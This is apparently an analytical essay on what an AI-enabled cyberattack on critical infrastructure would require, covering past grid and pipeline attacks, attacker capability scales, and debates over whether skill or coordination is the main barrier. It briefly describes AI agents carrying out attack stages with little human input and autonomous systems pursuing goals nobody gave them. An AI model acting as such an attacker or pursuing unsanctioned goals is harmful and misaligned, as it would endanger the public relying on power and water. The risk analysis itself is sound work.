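# What an AI system would need to carry out a large cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and what could stop it

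## What a large attack on infrastructure is, and what has happened so far

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would endanger public safety or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport and hospitals. A cyberattack on infrastructure targets the computers these services depend on, and succeeds when the service stops or the owner has to shut it down. Russia has done this to Ukraine several times since 2015, and at least one criminal group has done it for money in the United States. None of these attacks came close to leaving a large part of a country without power for days.

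AI systems now write software and work through long tasks with little supervision. Analysts disagree about how much that changes, mainly because they disagree about what has kept attacks small. Some think the limit is technical skill, which few people have and AI might give to many more. Others reply that a large attack means running many operations at once, which takes an organisation and not just a good programmer. Still others point to motive and recovery instead of ability. They think attacks have stayed small because hardly anyone who could mount a large one wants to, and because defenders repair what attackers break.

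### What counts as critical

Since 2001, US law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety (Congressional Research Service, *Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). The government sorts this infrastructure into 16 sectors, and private companies own much of it.

Officials have found this definition hard to apply because it depends on consequences. The Department of Homeland Security's first national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. A narrower list, meant for assets whose loss would be catastrophic for a region or the nation, held 1,404 entries in May 2021, of which the department ranked 88 in the top tier. An intrusion into "critical infrastructure" may therefore involve a facility whose loss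 would affect few people. Even an important facility can fail without interrupting service if the rest of the system has enough spare capacity. A better measure of an attack's size is how many people lost a service, for how long, and at what cost.

### Office computers and plant computers

A company that runs a pipeline or a power station has information technology (IT), the office computers, servers and networks that handle data. It also has operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps and switches. According to a 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, the main concern in IT is the data, while in OT human safety comes first and the physical process second. A short outage or a reboot is usually tolerable in IT, but even a momentary stop may be unacceptable in OT.

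Someone who breaks into a water company's office network can read its email and perhaps lock its billing records, but this doesn't change the water. To do that, an attacker would have to affect the equipment that treats and moves the water, and know what a given change does at that particular plant. NIST lists several ways in which operational technology (OT) differs from the standard products that every IT worker knows: proprietary operating systems, custom applications, specialised control algorithms, sometimes modified hardware, and networks that perhaps only control engineers understand. The equipment also lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office machines, so each site accumulates its own history, and two plants that do the same job can be quite different inside.

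In its guide for owners, NIST advises them to put control engineers, plant operators and security staff on one team before installing even a security tool, since a careless change could upset the process. If owners need that much expertise to change a plant safely, an outsider who wants a specific physical result presumably needs comparable expertise. But disturbing a plant is easier than running one, so an attacker who would accept any disruption needs to know less. In *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, a memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Knake warns that many industrial control systems are fragile enough for an intruder to cause harm by accident.

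### What attacks have done so far

The best-known attack on the OT of a power grid took place in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. The UK government's *Profile* (2025) of Russian military intelligence attributes it to Unit 74455 and reports that it left 230,000 people without power for one to six hours. A report by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, counted 225,000 customers, according to Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*. A customer is normally an account and often a household, so the number of people without power may have been higher than either figure. The attackers had studied that one utility for about six months. Its operators restored power within hours by running the grid manually, but their operations remained constrained for some time afterwards. A year later, the same Russian unit cut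 power to a fifth of Kyiv for a little over an hour.

The 2015 attack took half a year to prepare and cut power in one region for at most six hours. At the upper end, that comes to about 1.4 million person-hours, the number of people affected multiplied by the hours they went without power. The accidental blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada in 2003 left 50 million people without power for four days by Knake's figures, or 4.8 billion person-hours, about 3,500 times as many as the attack.

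The May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline was different because, as far as anyone could tell, the attackers never reached the OT. The pipeline runs from Texas to New York and carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Criminals attacked the company's business systems with ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays. *Colonial Pipeline Cyberattack Highlights Need for Better Federal and Private-Sector Preparedness*, by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that the company itself disconnected systems that monitor and control the pipeline as a precaution, and that five days later there was still no sign of a breach in them. The stoppage lasted five days and caused fuel shortages and higher prices along the coast. The Senate Republican Policy Committee (2021) mentions a school district in North Carolina that cancelled in-person classes for a day. The whole system was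 running again by 13 May, according to the Department of Energy's *Colonial Pipeline Cyber Incident*.

This complicates the distinction between IT and OT, but the distinction still holds. An attacker with no knowledge of pipelines stopped a pipeline because the owner could not be sure how far the intrusion went. But the owner's equipment still worked, and the owner decided when to restart it. An attack that depends on the victim's caution probably cannot keep a service down once the victim is confident that it is safe to restart.

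The most expensive case is NotPetya, malicious software that the Russian military released in June 2017. It targeted Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors and spread far beyond them. The White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", and its estimate of $10 billion is the usual figure for the total damage. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million and that ports closed around the world. It also cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. Published losses at six large companies based elsewhere add up to about $2.3 billion, already more than a fifth of the $10 billion, so ESET's figure probably measures infected machines or something similar rather than money.

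NotPetya matters for the argument about AI because it shows that an attack can cause very large financial losses without much control or coordination. The White House called it indiscriminate, and nobody had to plan a separate operation against each shipping line and biscuit maker. However, NotPetya did not keep a chosen service in a chosen place out of operation, and it did not black out a country.

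An attack on a Ukrainian telephone network in December 2023 affected more customers than any of the power cuts. Ukraine's security service blames Unit 74455 for the attack, which knocked out services at Kyivstar, the country's largest provider, with 24 million customers. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, McDonnell (2026) wrote in March 2026 that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. The Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* describes later intrusions at a minor British power plant and at water plants in 12 American states, but these do not change the order of magnitude of attacks so far.

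Everything above this level is hypothetical. The most frequently quoted figure comes from a scenario that Lloyd's (2015), the London insurance market, drew up with the University of Cambridge. In it, hackers shut down parts of the US grid and leave 93 million people without power in 15 states and Washington DC. The economy loses $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, and deaths rise as health and safety systems fail. Lloyd's warned that "scenarios are not predictions" and used this one to test whether insurers could survive a very bad year. It considered the event unlikely but still well within the once-in-200-years standard that insurers have to withstand.

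Lloyd's estimate of $243 billion works out at roughly $2,600 for each person who loses power. The 2003 blackout cost between $4 billion and $10 billion, or $80 to $200 per person. Lloyd's figure is therefore 13 to 33 times higher per person, before adjusting for inflation, and the difference must come from the scenario's assumptions about the length of the outage and its knock-on effects. Someone who doubts those assumptions can reject the $243 billion estimate and still accept that 93 million people would lose power. A more recent study, GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, considers a $100 billion attack, which it estimates would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record.

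RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed national security experts for a 2024 study, and many of them said that most of the highly resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. The public record of large disruptions is probably close to complete, because a blackout is difficult to hide, but it may not include cases where states have gained access to systems and not used it.

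### How much an attacker brings

RAND's study, which was about the theft of AI models, also supplied a scale for comparing attackers. The scale grades operations from OC1 to OC5 by operational capacity, meaning the people, skills, tools, money and organisation an actor can bring to one operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions, which set a rough ceiling for each level.

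| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Who works at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Many hobbyists |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Many individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access |
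| OC4 | 100, from a variety of professions | A year | $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

Each budget covers a single operation and leaves out whatever the actor had built beforehand. At OC4, that includes vast infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, so a criminal gang could not match an intelligence agency just by spending $10 million. The leading states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 is reserved for a handful of operations.

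Colonial's attackers look like OC3, and Unit 74455 would fit OC4. Knake thought a major attack on the US grid would need months of planning, significant resources and a team with a broad range of expertise, which in RAND's terms means OC4 or higher. He concluded that states were the principal threat and that terrorists were unlikely to have both the intent and the means. But he was writing before the present generation of AI, and much of the current dispute among analysts is over whether such an attack still requires that level of capability.

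RAND acknowledges that its scale combines several different things, which matters for AI. With human attackers, expertise, money and staff tend to grow together. But a lone person with a very capable model might have the knowledge of an OC3 group, the budget of an OC1 amateur and no colleagues, and the scale has no obvious place for that combination. The scale also barely covers industrial engineering, because a thief doesn't need it to copy a model.

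### Help for a human, and AI acting alone

Uplift is the increase in what an attacker can do, or in expected harm, that comes from using AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms. Efficacy uplift is a higher chance that an attack succeeds, volume uplift is an increase in the number of attacks, and target uplift is the ability to go after larger, more valuable or better defended victims.

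Suppose a group attempts ten attacks a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success does $1 million of damage. Expected harm is $1 million a year. If AI doubles both the success rate and the number of attempts, expected harm rises to $4 million a year, but each successful attack still does $1 million of damage. Only target uplift moves the group towards an attack on the scale of the Lloyd's scenario. A finding that AI has raised the total harm from cybercrime, even by a lot, is therefore weak evidence that it has brought a catastrophic attack closer.

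Autonomy is how much of an operation an AI system carries out without human direction. At the lowest level, a person asks a model questions and carries out the operation themselves. At higher levels, the person sets a goal and checks in occasionally. At the highest level, the person sets a goal and leaves, or the system pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Murray and colleagues distinguish misuse by humans from loss of control over autonomous systems. A fully autonomous attack could be either, depending on whether somebody wanted it.

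A model can provide high uplift with little autonomy. One that only answers questions could greatly help a team that lacks one kind of specialist, while one that works unattended but knows no more than its user mostly adds speed and volume. A system acting alone also has no human partner to notice that a plan has gone wrong weeks in, or to phone someone who knows the equipment, so it has to do these things itself or manage without them.

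### Requirements and bottlenecks

Whoever or whatever carries it out, a large attack that relies on AI would seem to need at least the following:

1. Skill, both in software and in the industrial process that the software controls.
2. Sustained planning, over something like the six months that preceded the 2015 attack in Ukraine, or longer.
3. Coordination of many pieces of work whose effects have to coincide.
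4. Compute, meaning the hardware and running time that AI models consume, and access to a capable enough model in the first place.
5. A model that does what the attacker asks, when its developer has probably trained it to refuse.

The bottleneck is the requirement whose absence stops the attack even when the others are met. GovAI calls much the same thing the binding constraint. A toy calculation shows why it matters, assuming that the attack needs all five requirements and that they are independent. If four each have a 90% chance of being in place and the fifth has a 1% chance, the chance of having all five is about 0.7%. Raising the four to 100% increases that to only 1%, while raising the fifth to 90% increases it to 59%.

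In practice, the requirements are less separate than this. Plenty of compute may allow enough repeated attempts to make up for mediocre skill, and a skilled attacker may get by with a weaker model. Once AI relieves one shortage, another becomes the limit, and which one depends on the attacker. A state that can already mount OC5 operations has the specialists and the organisation, so a better model may not remove any of its constraints. An amateur may be short of all five requirements. In the toy calculation, with every requirement at 10%, the chance of success is one in 100,000, and a model that supplies the skill perfectly raises it to one in 10,000.

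## The view that technical skill is the main barrier and AI is removing it

People who hold this view think that lack of skill is the main thing preventing attacks. They argue that the targets are weak, that some groups would readily attack them if they knew how, and that an AI model could teach them.

### An argument older than AI

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist then at Georgetown University, presented an early version of this view to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In *Testimony before the Special Oversight Panel on Terrorism*, Denning (2000) said that many hackers had the knowledge and tools to attack computer systems but generally no wish to cause violence or severe harm, while terrorists, who did want to cause such harm, seemed to lack the capability or motivation to do it through computers.

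Denning drew on a 1999 study from the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, which estimated that a group starting from scratch would need two to four years to reach the middle of three levels of capability and six to ten years to reach the top one, though a sponsor or hired help might shorten that. Denning wrote that for the time being "the truck bomb poses a much greater threat than the logic bomb," but expected the skill barrier to fall as a new generation of terrorists grew up with better tools.

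US intelligence reasoned in much the same way in 2013. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told Congress there was only a remote chance in the next two years of a major cyberattack on US infrastructure, meaning one with long and widespread effects such as a regional power outage. According to *Clapper Places Cyber at Top of Transnational Threat List*, he thought that states with the skill, such as Russia and China, were unlikely to use it, and that nobody else had it. GBH's *Is all the talk about cyberwarfare just hype* (2013) quotes the assessment as saying that most actors would lack the necessary "technical expertise and operational sophistication". In *Worldwide Cyber Threats*, Clapper (2015) still called a catastrophic attack remote and expected a series of low-to-moderate attacks instead.

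On this view, states capable of such an attack have held back because they fear retaliation, while everyone else has lacked the technical skill. If AI supplies that skill, fear of retaliation is the only remaining restraint, and some groups may not have that fear.

### What AI is supposed to change

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) applies this argument to AI. The report calls an AI system efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and scalable if adding computing power or copies lets it do the task many more times. Efficient systems that spread quickly increase the number of people who can carry out an attack, and scalable ones let each attacker strike more often. Targets that were not worth the labour before may then become worth attacking.

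Many of those extra targets would be small, since the large ones were already worth an expert's time. This is almost the opposite of target uplift, the move to bigger victims that Murray and colleagues describe. Brundage and colleagues also expect individual attacks to become more effective, but they give much stronger reasons to expect more attacks than to expect any single enormous one. Their argument also assumes that defences fail to keep up. In 2018 they knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI.

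*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to infrastructure. In one of its three illustrations, future AI systems help small non-state groups, such as terrorists, attack essential services. These groups may be more willing than states to do so because they are less accountable and fear retaliation less. The paper presents this as a possible threat and makes no claim about how likely it is.

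Deterrence by punishment, or the threat of retaliation, works on attackers whom the victim can identify and who have something to lose. A government has territory, armed forces and an economy, while a small group may have nothing that a foreign military could usefully hit. Brundage and colleagues also expect AI to make attacks harder to trace, and think that anonymity and distance from the victims could make people more willing to attack. Against such attackers, defenders are left with deterrence by denial, which means making an attack so difficult or expensive that it isn't worth trying. If the skill argument is right, the technical difficulty of these attacks has provided much of that denial at no expense to defenders.

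But non-state groups differ a lot in what they want. A criminal gang like the one that stopped Colonial Pipeline wants money and wants to stay out of prison, and both are reasons not to black out a region. According to Denning's summary, the Monterey researchers looked at five types of terrorist group and thought that only religious ones were likely to seek the most damaging capability. They also judged that mass disruption would be against hackers' own interests. So the claim that non-state groups are harder to deter is plausible for some terrorists but weak for most criminals.

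Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that mass harm requires both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. People who master a difficult field tend to have discipline, a career and a lot to lose. He argues that AI breaks this correlation by giving expertise to people who have none of these.

Suppose, for illustration, that in a population of a million, 1,000 people have the skill for some attack and 100 want to carry it out. If skill and desire were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.1. If skilled people are a tenth as likely as others to want to carry it out, the expected number is about 0.01. If AI then gave everyone the skill, the number would rise to 100 in either case, which is a 10,000-fold increase with the negative correlation and a 1,000-fold increase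 without it.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that the people who stand to gain most from such help may never use it. Many violent individuals are erratic and may lack the patience for a project that takes months, even with an AI guiding them. He calls this "very flimsy protection", because the motive has to arise only once. In the toy example, if each of the 100 people has a 1% chance of going through with an attack in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is 63%. If each has a 0.01% chance, it is 1%. Nobody has measured the individual probability for infrastructure attacks, and the conclusion depends heavily on it.

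Amodei is also writing mainly about biological weapons. He extends the reasoning to cyberattacks but considers them much less likely to kill people, and thinks defenders have a better chance of keeping up. His argument therefore applies less well to attacks on power and water systems. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible has little reason to choose a power cut, so the people to consider are those who want disruption for its own sake or for a political end.

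### What security specialists and former officials say

People who protect industrial systems make a narrower claim. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, quoted several of them in August. Diana Kelley of Noma Security said that AI lowers the time, cost and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks said that attackers might once have needed to obtain specialised equipment or study its manuals before they could do anything with it. In November, specialists told Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, that attacking operational technology used to take expertise and effort that deterred hackers, and that AI is lowering that barrier while also giving defenders new tools.

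Sabin also explains why the weaknesses remain. Under President Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water utilities adopt basic cybersecurity measures, then withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. John Gallagher of the security firm Viakoo argued that attackers will keep the advantage as long as defence depends on budget cycles and multiyear legislation. These specialists work for companies that sell protection, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the agency's withdrawal of its policy is documented.

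Axios' *The Big One* (February 2026) features seven former officials and security experts, who considered attacks on a larger scale. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, worried that AI would speed adversaries up and that nobody could control who had access to tools able to "paralyze a country". Jen Easterly, former head of the US cybersecurity agency, said that AI was scaling up existing weaknesses rather than creating entirely new risk. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, expected an attack on a few targets or one industry, since it would make no sense to use the best weapons on everything at once.

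Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was sure that an attack of unprecedented scale would come, perhaps in one year or in five, and he suspected Russia would carry it out. But in 2013 Clapper had already counted Russia among the states with the necessary skill, so Hayden's forecast gives little support to the idea that a lack of skill has prevented such an attack.

| Source | What AI changes | Whom it helps |
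|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Number of attackers, frequency of attacks, number of targets worth attacking | Anyone who can afford the systems |
| Bernardi and colleagues | Number of attackers | Small non-state groups |
| Amodei | Expertise | Malicious people of average ability, and to some extent experts |
| Panetta, in Axios | Speed, and who has access | Existing adversaries and anyone else who gets the tools |
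| Kelley and Mueller, in Sabin | Expertise, time and cost | Mainly state-backed hackers |
| Alspach | Expertise and effort | Hackers whom specialised equipment used to put off |

The specialists in the August article were mostly discussing state-backed hackers. The prediction about terrorists and lone individuals comes from general reasoning about technology. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a model's 73% success rate on expert hacking exercises and, within a few lines, raises the prospect of large attacks by terrorist organisations and individuals. Success in such exercises may not carry over to a real plant.

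### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the argument out formally, but a fair reconstruction would be:

1. Much critical infrastructure is poorly protected and will remain so for years.
2. Some groups would cause a large disruption if they could, and the threat of retaliation does not restrain them.
3. What has stopped them is a lack of technical skill.
4. AI supplies that skill cheaply to anyone who has access to a capable model.
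5. Therefore large attacks will become more likely, unless protection improves faster than the models do.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a lack of skill has stopped these groups. Someone could accept everything else in the list, including that AI makes an excellent tutor, and still expect no large attack if the groups also lacked money, people, patience or interest. Denning offered several such explanations in 2000: terrorists prefer methods they know will work, the effects of a cyberattack are hard to control, and a cyberattack has less emotional impact than a bomb unless it injures someone. The 2013 assessment also mentioned operational sophistication alongside expertise, and a model that explains how equipment works does not automatically give a group that sophistication.

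Weak protection also makes it harder to attribute the rarity of large attacks to scarce skill, because poorly protected systems should take less skill to attack. *Growing cyber threat to US infrastructure* (2013) reports that the same 2013 assessment held that "unsophisticated" attacks could get into poorly protected power networks, yet rated a major attack as remote. If getting in was already fairly easy, what was scarce must have been the industrial skill of turning access into a large and lasting loss of service. The view is most defensible in this form, but public models may help least with this skill, because much of the relevant knowledge concerns proprietary equipment and the peculiarities of individual sites.

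Defenders of the skill argument can reasonably reply that a group may show no interest in a method because it would take six to ten years to learn. Alspach mentions effort together with expertise, and the two are hard to separate, since people rarely pursue what they think is beyond them. If AI cut ten years to one, some groups that never considered a cyberattack might begin to. But they would choose one only if it became more attractive than their other options, and AI makes some of those easier too.

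### What would confirm or refute it

Past attacks cannot show whether skill is the main barrier, because skilled attackers have almost always had money and staff as well. Amateurs have done little damage and states have done more, which fits the skill argument and competing explanations equally well.

The best confirmation of this view would be if a known group with a long-standing motive suddenly caused far more serious disruption than before, without new money or members, and there was evidence that a model had supplied the missing knowledge. The view would also look strong if investigators repeatedly found that groups had chosen a target and gathered the people, then given up because nobody understood the equipment. A rise in the number of small incidents would be weak evidence, because easier attacks should produce that whether or not skill is the main barrier to large ones.

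Experiments can help show whether AI can supply the skill an attack requires, but they cannot show that skill was what would-be attackers lacked. Researchers could give novices a model and see whether they match experts on a cyber range, a simulated network built for safe testing. Results of roughly this kind are accumulating. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported new research in October that suggests models are improving.

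Evidence against the view would include groups that had the skill, the access and a grievance but did not attack. A long period without a large attack after capable models became widely available would also count, but a few years would be weak evidence. If the chance of a large attack were 10% a year, three years would pass without one 73% of the time. Amodei takes the danger seriously but would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible.

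Denning noted in 2000 that powerful, easy-to-use hacking tools were already free on thousands of websites, and in the quarter-century since, no terrorist group is known to have caused a large infrastructure failure by computer. This suggests that free, easy-to-use tools alone do not lead to such attacks. It is weaker evidence about today's AI models, because the older tools did not help their users understand unfamiliar industrial systems.

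The attacks of summer 2026 are also inconclusive. US officials warned in August that hackers were using AI-written code against industrial equipment, but Sabin reports that the disruption appeared limited and that suspected Iranian hackers had been studying such equipment for a long time. AI seems to have saved them time. The skill argument is right about terrorists and lone individuals only if AI can give similar help to people who have never studied the equipment.

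## The view that running many operations at once is the main barrier

Some analysts think that attackers mainly lack organisation, because blacking out much of a country means working against many separate sites, each with its own equipment and staff. Even if a model could explain any piece of industrial equipment to anyone who asked, someone using it would still be one person facing all of those sites. These analysts can accept that AI makes individuals more skilled and still doubt that this brings anyone close to causing a catastrophe.

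### What a $100 billion attack would take

In its study of the US power grid, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) argues that the main barrier is running many operations at once. GovAI examined one scenario, an AI-enabled cyberattack that does $100 billion of economic damage, to determine what the attackers would need and how that should inform assessments of AI risk. It estimates that this much damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week.

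GovAI then analysed two broad ways of causing such a blackout. Attackers might physically damage critical grid equipment, or they might set off a cascading blackout, in which a failure spreads from one part of the grid to the next, and then keep the power off while operators try to restore it. GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck in either case, so no one skill or tool would be enough to make the attack possible. The barrier seems to be operational capacity, particularly the capacity to coordinate diverse capabilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

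Attacking many sites is harder when each requires different work. An attacker could repeat the same operation at a hundred identical sites, and a small team of specialists could work through three different sites in turn. But an attacker facing a hundred different sites would need many specialists working on different problems at the same time, and someone to make their results fit together. In 2025, John Halstead, a research fellow at GovAI, told Transformer for its article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that the tasks in a cyberattack are very diverse and demand a lot of autonomous action in unfamiliar environments, which he called "a very high capability bar".

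Someone who thinks skill is the main barrier could accept much of this. A general-purpose model supplies many skills at once, so needing a wide range of skills is no great obstacle to an attacker who has such a model. The disagreement is then about whether an attacker with easy access to every specialism would still lack something. GovAI's finding implies that the attacker would, because specialists who each know their own job do not automatically make up a working operation.

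### Checking the scale

Published figures allow a rough check of GovAI's claim that its scenario is about 10,000 times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record.

| Event | Affected | Hours without power | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack in Ukraine, December 2015 | 225,000 customers | Up to 6 | Up to 1.35 million customer-hours |
| Accidental blackout in North America, 2003 | 50 million people | 96 | 4.8 billion person-hours |
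| GovAI's scenario | 100 million people | 168 | 16.8 billion person-hours |

Dividing 16.8 billion by 1.35 million gives about 12,400, which agrees with GovAI. But the first figure is based on people and the second on customers. Writers often confuse the two, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Electrical risk* (2019) gives the same 225,000 as a number of people. If each customer account served 2.5 people, the ratio would fall to about 5,000. Without that adjustment, the ratio would be about 75,000 if everyone had got their power back after one hour, the short end of the published range. "Four orders of magnitude" is a fair round figure because the ratio can't be estimated much more precisely.

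Most of the increase comes from the number of people affected. That number is about 444 times the number of customers affected by the Ukrainian attack, while the outage lasts 28 times as long. Keeping one site out of service for longer does little to increase the number of people affected. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days in July 2026, which is 16 times as long as the longest outage in the Ukrainian attack, but the loss of one small plant need not leave anyone without electricity.

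The 2003 blackout weakens GovAI's argument, though perhaps not by much. It happened without any coordination, and GovAI's scenario is only 3.5 times as large in person-hours. A cascade can evidently spread over a very wide area without a separate attack on each part. However, the grid's operators restored power within four days, with nobody working against them. In GovAI's version of this route, attackers must sustain the blackout as well as trigger it, and an accident provides little evidence of how hard that would be.

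GovAI's cost estimate also affects how much organisation an attacker appears to need. A cost of $100 billion spread over 100 million people and seven days is about $143 per person per day. The 2003 blackout cost between $20 and $50 per person per day, before adjusting for inflation. Prices have risen considerably since then, and a week without power probably costs more per day than a shorter outage because stocks and backup fuel run down. Still, if the true daily cost were closer to the 2003 figure, a blackout would have to be even larger or longer to reach $100 billion. Lloyd's figures suggest that a blackout affecting fewer people could reach that total. Its scenario implies a cost of $2,600 per person, so about 38 million people would be enough, although some would have to lose power for longer than a week.

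Damage can also rise faster than the number of sites affected. In the Cambridge study of London's electricity network, the estimated daily economic impact of an attack is £20.6 million if it affects four sites and £111.4 million if it affects 14. The larger attack affects 3.5 times as many sites and costs 5.4 times as much. The attack in GovAI's scenario costs around $14 billion a day, roughly a hundred times the higher London figure. The two grids differ too much to calculate a number of targets from this comparison, but the difference in cost is compatible with GovAI's "dozens to hundreds" of targets and hard to reconcile with only a handful.

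An attacker with more modest aims needs less coordination. GovAI regards grid attacks that cause $10 billion of damage as qualitatively easier. NotPetya caused about that much damage with little direction from the attackers, though Halstead told Transformer that very large attacks more often cost hundreds of millions. The argument that coordination is the main barrier therefore applies to attackers who want to keep a chosen service off over a wide area, and much less to those who don't mind where the damage falls. Catastrophic harm could also occur without anyone coordinating a hundred operations. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a rise in the volume of attacks could make accidental catastrophes more likely, and many small attacks could add up to a catastrophic effect.

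### Why organisations find such operations hard

Scholars wrote about the organisational side of cyberattacks well before AI agents existed. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) counted more than 40 states with some sort of publicly established military cyber command, and at least a dozen more that planned to create one. Yet only a few nations carry out the most significant operations, as the Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted when it invited Smeets to discuss his book *No Shortcuts*. Even those few struggle to turn their capabilities into battlefield victories.

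Smeets explains this gap by listing five things that an effective cyber command has to build: people, exploits, a toolset, infrastructure and an organisational structure. A government can hire programmers, but technical knowledge is only part of what it needs. Exploits are programs or methods that take advantage of a flaw in software. The toolset is the rest of the software a unit works with, and the infrastructure includes the computers and facilities it needs to prepare and run operations. Smeets puts people first and thinks outsiders underestimate how much time and money are involved.

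A state can buy some of these things from contractors, but the coordination that makes them work together is harder to buy, and it gets more difficult as the organisation grows. Ten people can form 45 pairs, 100 can form 4,950, and 1,000 can form almost 500,000. Each step up RAND's scale from OC3 multiplies the staff by ten, and so multiplies the possible pairs by about a hundred. Organisations cope by dividing staff into units and passing information through managers, which takes time and loses detail.

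Even the best-funded forces have this trouble. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, attributes much of US Cyber Command's slowness to the design it inherited from the National Security Agency, the country's electronic spying service, whose culture prizes patience. As a result, operations that could help in a crisis within hours take weeks or months. According to the article, the cause was usually neither skill nor technology. If that is right, better hackers or software would have done little to speed up Cyber Command.

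Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that the difficulty lies in the operations themselves, because attackers who gain speed, intensity or control tend to lose some of the other two. Speed is how quickly attackers can prepare and carry out an operation, intensity is how much damage they do, and control is how far they can determine what happens. He concluded from a case study of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine that these constraints had limited the usefulness of cyber operations.

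The Ukrainian attacks fit this view reasonably well. In 2015, the attackers prepared for about half a year and caused a blackout of a few hours, limited to the areas served by three regional utilities. NotPetya did far more damage, but the attackers had much less control over it.

Healey (2022) objected that this assessment of cyber operations ignores several key factors. In reply, Maschmeyer (2022) agreed that these operations are useful in many strategic contexts. But he maintained that they always face the trilemma because they always rely on secret exploitation, so they tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

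How far the trilemma applies to a $100 billion attack depends on whether the attackers have a deadline. A government at war wants results by a certain date and has to accept less damage or less control to get them in time. A group with no deadline could ease that tradeoff by working slowly. But it would then have to stay hidden at dozens of sites for longer, and a defender who noticed the intrusion at one of them could warn the others.

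In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security at Cornell University, argued that general claims about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage are misguided, because the answer depends on the skills of the particular organisations on each side. Slayton analysed the balance in terms of costs, which depend mainly on the organisational skill needed to create and manage complex technology efficiently. In this account, attackers often succeed because defenders manage their systems badly and attackers usually have simpler goals.

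That last advantage disappears when the attackers' goal is complicated. Slayton pointed out that precise physical effects can be very costly to achieve, and used Stuxnet as a test case. Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Slayton estimated that it very likely cost the attackers much more than the defenders. It targeted one kind of facility in one country. Keeping a service down for a week by attacking dozens or hundreds of sites is a more complicated goal. Slayton's reasoning suggests that if a grid were badly protected, its systems would be easier to get into, but the whole operation would still not be cheap.

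Defenders also have organisational failings. CSIS judges that the US government needs to improve its handling of smaller cyberattacks, especially coordination between agencies and centralised leadership during emergencies. On Slayton's approach, this helps attackers, because a modestly organised attacker may succeed against a poorly organised defender.

### What AI could relax

Of Smeets's five elements, AI most obviously helps with technical staff and the exploits and tools they produce. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) identifies an emerging trend of AI agents carrying out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. An agent here is an AI system that can act and adapt its decisions to changing conditions, as well as produce text. This is a change from 2025, when the security technologist Bruce Schneier told Transformer that the results of early attempts to have an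 AI break into a network by itself were "not great".

GAO gives the example of an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to launch a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly used credentials stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. The attacker did what sounds like an organisation's work by repeating a simple method wherever it worked. AI supplies this kind of scale most readily, but such scale doesn't help much where each site presents a different problem.

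A second GAO case is closer to a division of labour. In June 2026, investigators described a laboratory in which several AI agents studied security research, tested malicious code against different protective products and reported the results. A human team would have split this work among researchers, testers and someone to write up the findings. However, the agents worked in test environments their owner controlled, where they could repeat a failed test with few consequences. In an operation against real sites, each failure gives defenders information.

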